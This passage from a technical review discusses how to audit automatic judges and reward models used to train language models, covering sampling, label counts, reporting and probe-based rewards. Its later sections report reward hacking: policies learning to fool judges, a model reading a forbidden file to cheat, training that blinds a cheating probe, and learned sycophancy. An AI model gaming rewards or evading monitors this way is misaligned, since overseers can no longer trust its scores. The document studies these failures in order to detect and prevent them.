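Overseers should label high-scoring outputs at a higher rate than the rest because training makes outputs like them more common. Suppose 2% of outputs exploit an error in the judge, and all of these score in the top tenth. A random sample of 100 outputs will contain two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. If the auditor instead draws 50 outputs from the top tenth and 50 from the rest, the sample will contain ten on average.

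Suppose an auditor labels 50 outputs from each of two groups, or strata, that contain 10% and 90% of all outputs. If the auditor finds 10 exploits in the smaller stratum and none in the larger, 10% of the labeled outputs are exploits. This overestimates the rate across all outputs because the smaller stratum makes up half the sample. Weighting each stratum by its share of all outputs corrects the estimate to 0.1 × 10/50 + 0.9 × 0/50 = 0.02, or 2%.

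The weights give the right overall rate only if the auditor samples at random within each stratum. In the example where fluency misled the evaluator, the false-positive rate was 50% for fluent inaccurate answers, 10% for plain ones and 30% overall. An auditor who checked only fluent answers because they seemed suspicious would report 50%, while one who checked only plain answers because they were quick to check would report 10%. Searching for suspicious outputs is still a good way to find exploits, but the results shouldn't be included in the estimated rate.

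Overseers can also stratify their measurements by difficulty or task. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In another study they describe, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict which incomplete tests would reward faulty code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.

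### How many labels?

For a simple random sample, the binomial distribution gives the number of inaccurate answers needed to estimate a false-positive rate f:

number of inaccurate answers = 1.96² × f × (1 − f) / margin²

With f = 0.3 and a margin of ±0.05, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323, inaccurate answers. The auditor doesn't know in advance which answers are inaccurate, so if 20% of them are, finding 323 means labelling about 1,610 answers.

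Using the judge's verdicts as strata reduces this number. Let a be the share of accepted answers that are inaccurate, and b the share of rejected answers that are. The judge accepts 78% of answers, so

false-positive rate = 0.78 × a / (0.78 × a + 0.22 × b)

In the running example, a is 0.077 and b is 0.636, which gives 0.3. Errors in a affect the result more than errors in b, and under the usual large-sample approximation, the best split assigns 82% of labels to accepted answers. About 1,210 labels then achieve the same margin, if the judge has marked enough answers to estimate the 78% precisely.

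| Margin of error | Inaccurate answers needed | Labels, simple random sample | Labels, strata by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 81 | 400 | 300 |
| ±0.05 | 323 | 1,610 | 1,210 |
| ±0.03 | 897 | 4,480 | 3,350 |

These figures apply when each answer comes from a different question. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although some of this correlation may come from the question's difficulty. At that correlation, eight answers to one question give as much information as about 1.7 answers to different questions (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

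Finding no errors is weak evidence that none exist. If 300 randomly chosen outputs contain no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Why the judge should not audit itself

In the training example, an audit by the judge that supplied the reward would have missed the fall in accuracy. A different judge may not help if it makes the same mistakes. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, reasoning models supplied the reward and a separate "gold" judge was meant to provide the trustworthy score. The policy learned to write answers that fooled the gold judge too, and won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark.

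An auditor's mistakes do the most harm when they coincide with the judge's. Suppose an auditor misses half of all inaccurate answers, regardless of the judge's verdict. Of the 200 in the running example, the auditor finds 100, including 30 that the judge accepted, so the estimated false-positive rate is still 30%. Now suppose the auditor misses half of the inaccurate answers that fooled the judge and no others. The auditor finds 170, including 30 that the judge accepted, and the estimate falls to 18%. An auditor should therefore use evidence the judge didn't have, such as a web search or the result of running the code.

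### What to report

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train policies with automatic evaluators. The table groups the protocol's main items by the kind of support each has.

| What to report | Main support |
|---|---|
| False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end | Theory for random errors, and the arithmetic of a changing mix of answers |
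| A trusted score beside the training reward | Theory and several experiments |
| Separate tests of each error type, and attacks on language-model judges | Several experiments |
| Results from several model families, with random-reward baselines and recent benchmarks | Several experiments that disagree |
| The evaluator's version and settings | One audit |
| The chance of success in several attempts, as well as in one | One experiment with wrong answer keys |
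| The accuracy of the rewards when the policy's own majority answer serves as the key | Simple logic, with one experiment as illustration |
| Checks of answer keys, and removal of cheating from examples copied from other models | Single experiments |

The case for measuring J twice is strong in principle. But Gupta and Joshi call the change in error rates during training a hypothesis for evaluators that have an answer key, because their main evidence comes from the judge described earlier, which didn't have one.

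Some recommendations supported by only one study are still worth following because they take little effort. One example is reporting a mathematics checker's configuration, which takes one line. In the audit of settings, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

In one experiment that rewarded answers for matching the majority answer, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong majority. Measuring only the accuracy of the majority answers would have made the rewards look much less accurate than they were.

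There is less evidence on copied examples. Cheating appeared in 1.2% of the examples, and two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The survey's evidence also comes mostly from one family of models, since 44 of its 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

The protocol doesn't specify how to draw the audit sample or how many labels to collect. It also has no separate item for rubric faults, though Gupta and Joshi list separating these from the judge's errors as an open problem. One way to separate them is to compare answers with and without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues do.

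### Do explicit features help?

If the features a reward model perceives are named, an auditor can measure the error in each. Laguna and colleagues did this for their ten concepts, and also tested which concept labels are most worth collecting. Their best method selected the labels likely to reduce the model's uncertainty the most. Concept accuracy rose faster than with randomly chosen labels, which is useful to an auditor, but accuracy in predicting preferences, the model's main task, stayed about the same.

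A list can also be far too long to audit by hand. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes SARM, a reward model that adds up tens of thousands of internal features, most of them inactive for any one answer. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of preference judgments, and the best ordinary reward model with about 8 billion parameters scored 71.8. But SARM scored slightly lower on factuality (68.5 against 69.7) and safety (91.3 against 94.2). Increasing the weight on one safety feature raised the rewards of safe answers to safety questions and left other rewards largely unchanged, so an auditor who finds a bad weight can change it.

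SARM's developers considered it infeasible to interpret every feature manually, so they had GPT-4o name each feature from passages that activated it. One feature with a positive weight is named "Ethical considerations", but its sample passages include a stock closing line that invites further questions. An auditor who trusted the name could miss that a polite ending can raise the reward.

Each feature that a reward model labels adds its own errors. If a model labels ten features, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it will get all ten right for only about 60% of answers. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied feature errors in models that identify bird species from features such as the colour of the back. Reversing 10% of the feature labels in training lowered species accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Reversing 40% lowered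 species accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%, even though the model still got 85.4% of individual features right. About 23% of the features accounted for most of the loss, and irrelevant features gained weight, as the two-feature formula would predict.

Correcting the features after training did not undo the damage from wrong labels. When Park and colleagues supplied the right value for every feature, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, but the one trained with 40% of labels reversed reached only 53.1%, presumably because its weights were wrong too. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different training loss reduces the harm from wrong labels. Reward models may be less fragile than bird classifiers. If ten concepts have equal weight, one wrong mark changes the reward by only a tenth of its range,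 whereas one wrong mark can make a classifier choose the wrong species.

More favourable evidence comes from QA-LIGN, a 2025 method cited in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026). It splits the reward into a separate check for each principle, and its developers report better alignment.

### What a list leaves out

A fixed list of features can't reveal errors in a feature that nobody thought to include. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts without a list. It proposes explanations for the reward based on differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, then tests them by editing answers and checking whether the reward changes.

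Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for problems before training by testing which internal features differ between preferred and rejected answers. To test whether they could remove unwanted traits, they planted traits such as overconfidence in the data for 5% of prompts. Subtracting a trait's score from the reward substantially reduced the trait, as did several other methods, though the amount varied by trait and method. Removing the suspicious words from the data was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer.

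A model can learn things from its training data that don't appear in any single item. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. A language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training pairs, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Training on these pairs still made the model much more likely to give in. One possible reason is that a more sycophantic model had written most of the preferred answers, and the trained model learned the general difference between the two models that wrote the answers.

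Removing 30,000 suspicious training pairs helped only slightly. Fel and colleagues had more success penalizing the training preference's dependence on an internal direction associated with sycophancy. This kept sycophancy near its original level and preserved the other benefits of training. The simplest lesson for overseers is to test the trained policy directly, since an audit of the training pairs would have found almost nothing.

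### Internal features as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal features to reduce false claims. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, to imitate labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One probe flagged doubtful claims in answers from Gemma-3-12B. Gemma then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections. The scoring probes used the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not raise its reward by changing its own activations.

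On validation data, the probe ranked a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the time. On the trained policy's outputs, 85–88% of the claims the probe flagged were false, but it caught only 56–61% of all false claims. A monitor with a high validation score can therefore miss about four in ten errors in use. These results don't show that the probe got worse, because the validation score measures something different from the other two figures.

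The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy making fewer errors. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them while the policy was still writing the answer, which seems to have led it to write the rest more carefully. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000 in web-search fees.

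Prasad and colleagues then checked for side effects. The policy's answers contained about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer against 63.6), so the reduction in errors did not come from making fewer claims. Its scores on standard benchmarks were similar, and Gemini picked its answers 50.9% of the time.

Their detailed results also show that when the monitor flagged a true claim by mistake, the original model left it intact 29–44% of the time, but the trained policy almost never did. This happened about once per answer. The 58% figure already accounts for this damage, but an audit that counted only false claims would have missed it. The same Gemini pipeline supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but reported no error rate for the pipeline.

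Fel and colleagues used an internal feature to discourage cheating. Qwen3.5-9B had to reach a target number by arithmetic, but could look up the target in a prohibited file. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted an internal score for cheating from the reward, cheating nearly disappeared, and the model solved 96–98% of problems honestly. Cheating also fell from 30% to at most 0.4% on chess puzzles that were not part of the training.

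The original probe became worse at recognising cheating when training could directly adjust the activations it read. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 0.98 (J = 0.96) to 0.57 (J = 0.14). When training could not directly adjust them, balanced accuracy was between 0.87 and 0.90. A new probe trained on fresh labels reached 0.97–0.98 in every case. But all these tests used the original model's outputs, so they don't show how well either probe would detect a new form of cheating.

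*Honesty Is a Race* cites a similar finding, that training with GRPO can rotate the internal direction a probe reads while a refitted probe stays accurate. Overseers should therefore keep the old probe to check whether the existing monitor still works, and fit a new one to check whether the information is still there to read.

A crude reward can cause problems even when the monitor is accurate. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, Mistral-7B's reward came entirely from a harmfulness feature. The model's harmfulness score on one set of dangerous prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the share of safe prompts it answered also fell, from 98% to 80%, the lowest the researchers would accept when choosing a version.

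### Fewer false positives or a higher J?

Gupta and Joshi found conflicting advice on what overseers should measure. One study recommends evaluators with high precision, meaning most of the answers they accept are correct, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J.

The case for precision is strongest when the policy can learn to exploit false positives, which can make training plateau or collapse. In theory, a low false-positive rate also matters when a system generates many answers and keeps the best, because even a rare false positive will eventually turn up. However, one evaluator improved training even though only 25–39% of the answers it accepted were correct. It helped when its verdicts were used to adjust the weights of votes, but not when they were used to discard answers. Precision also depends on what share of all the answers are correct, so it can fall when that share falls,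 even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same.

The rule with the higher J isn't always the better one, even when errors are random. With the three independent readings described earlier, a majority vote has the higher J, but requiring all three to agree lets through far fewer inaccurate answers. The GRPO formula predicts that a policy with 80% accurate answers would learn 1.4 times as fast from the majority vote, while one with 20% accurate answers would learn 1.2 times as fast from the unanimous rule. The stricter rule therefore seems better early in training on hard problems. It also seems better whenever an audit finds false positives that the policy can learn to produce.

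### A better evaluator or a statistical correction?

Replacing a poor evaluator with a more accurate one may improve the trained policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, is far more accurate than a rule-based checker, yet using it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A checklist judge produced better policies than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard benchmark.

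Correcting rewards for known error rates has sometimes produced larger gains, although they aren't directly comparable with xVerify's because the models and baselines differed. With real evaluators, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward in one study, and up to 6.7 points on mathematics in another. The studies applied the corrections after GRPO had rescaled the rewards; the rescaling would have cancelled them if they had been applied first. Nobody has tested the corrections against exploitable false positives, and one correction failed on the wrong answer keys described earlier.

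Better evaluators can have the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers trained a judge to reject the empty or meaningless outputs that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen, but a new search found other text that the judge wrongly accepted 8.75–31% of the time.

An audit can help a developer choose between correcting for the evaluator's errors and getting a better evaluator. If the error rates are stable and similar across kinds of answer, a correction takes little work and its assumptions are reasonable. If false positives are concentrated in answers that are becoming more common, the developer needs an evaluator that rejects those answers. Both remedies depend on knowing the errors, so it makes sense to pay for the audit's labels first.

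### Can people audit work they cannot judge?

Every sample-size calculation above assumes that the labels are true. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and AI systems criticise scientific papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They rated 60.0% of the criticisms from a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues that the AI reviewers raised did not appear in the human reviews.

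People's overall verdicts were also unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If an audit treated one person's verdict as the truth, this kind of disagreement would lead to errors in its labels.

However, the results don't support replacing people with AI reviewers. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. They also repeated each other more, with an overlap of 21% between different AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers. Adding AI reviewers would therefore bring in fewer new perspectives than adding people.

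The study relied on scientists to decide which criticisms were right. This suggests that experts can often check a specific criticism even if they would not have found it themselves. An AI reviewer could point to possible errors in a long answer, and an expert could check each one. But nobody would check for errors that the AI reviewer missed, so the expert should also examine some randomly chosen passages. Expert checks are also slow. At the study's average of 9.5 minutes per criticism, 1,210 labels would take about 190 hours.

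A computer can check a formal mathematical proof that no person could follow. Gupta and Joshi point out that this establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from the problem someone meant to solve. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks recorded 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.
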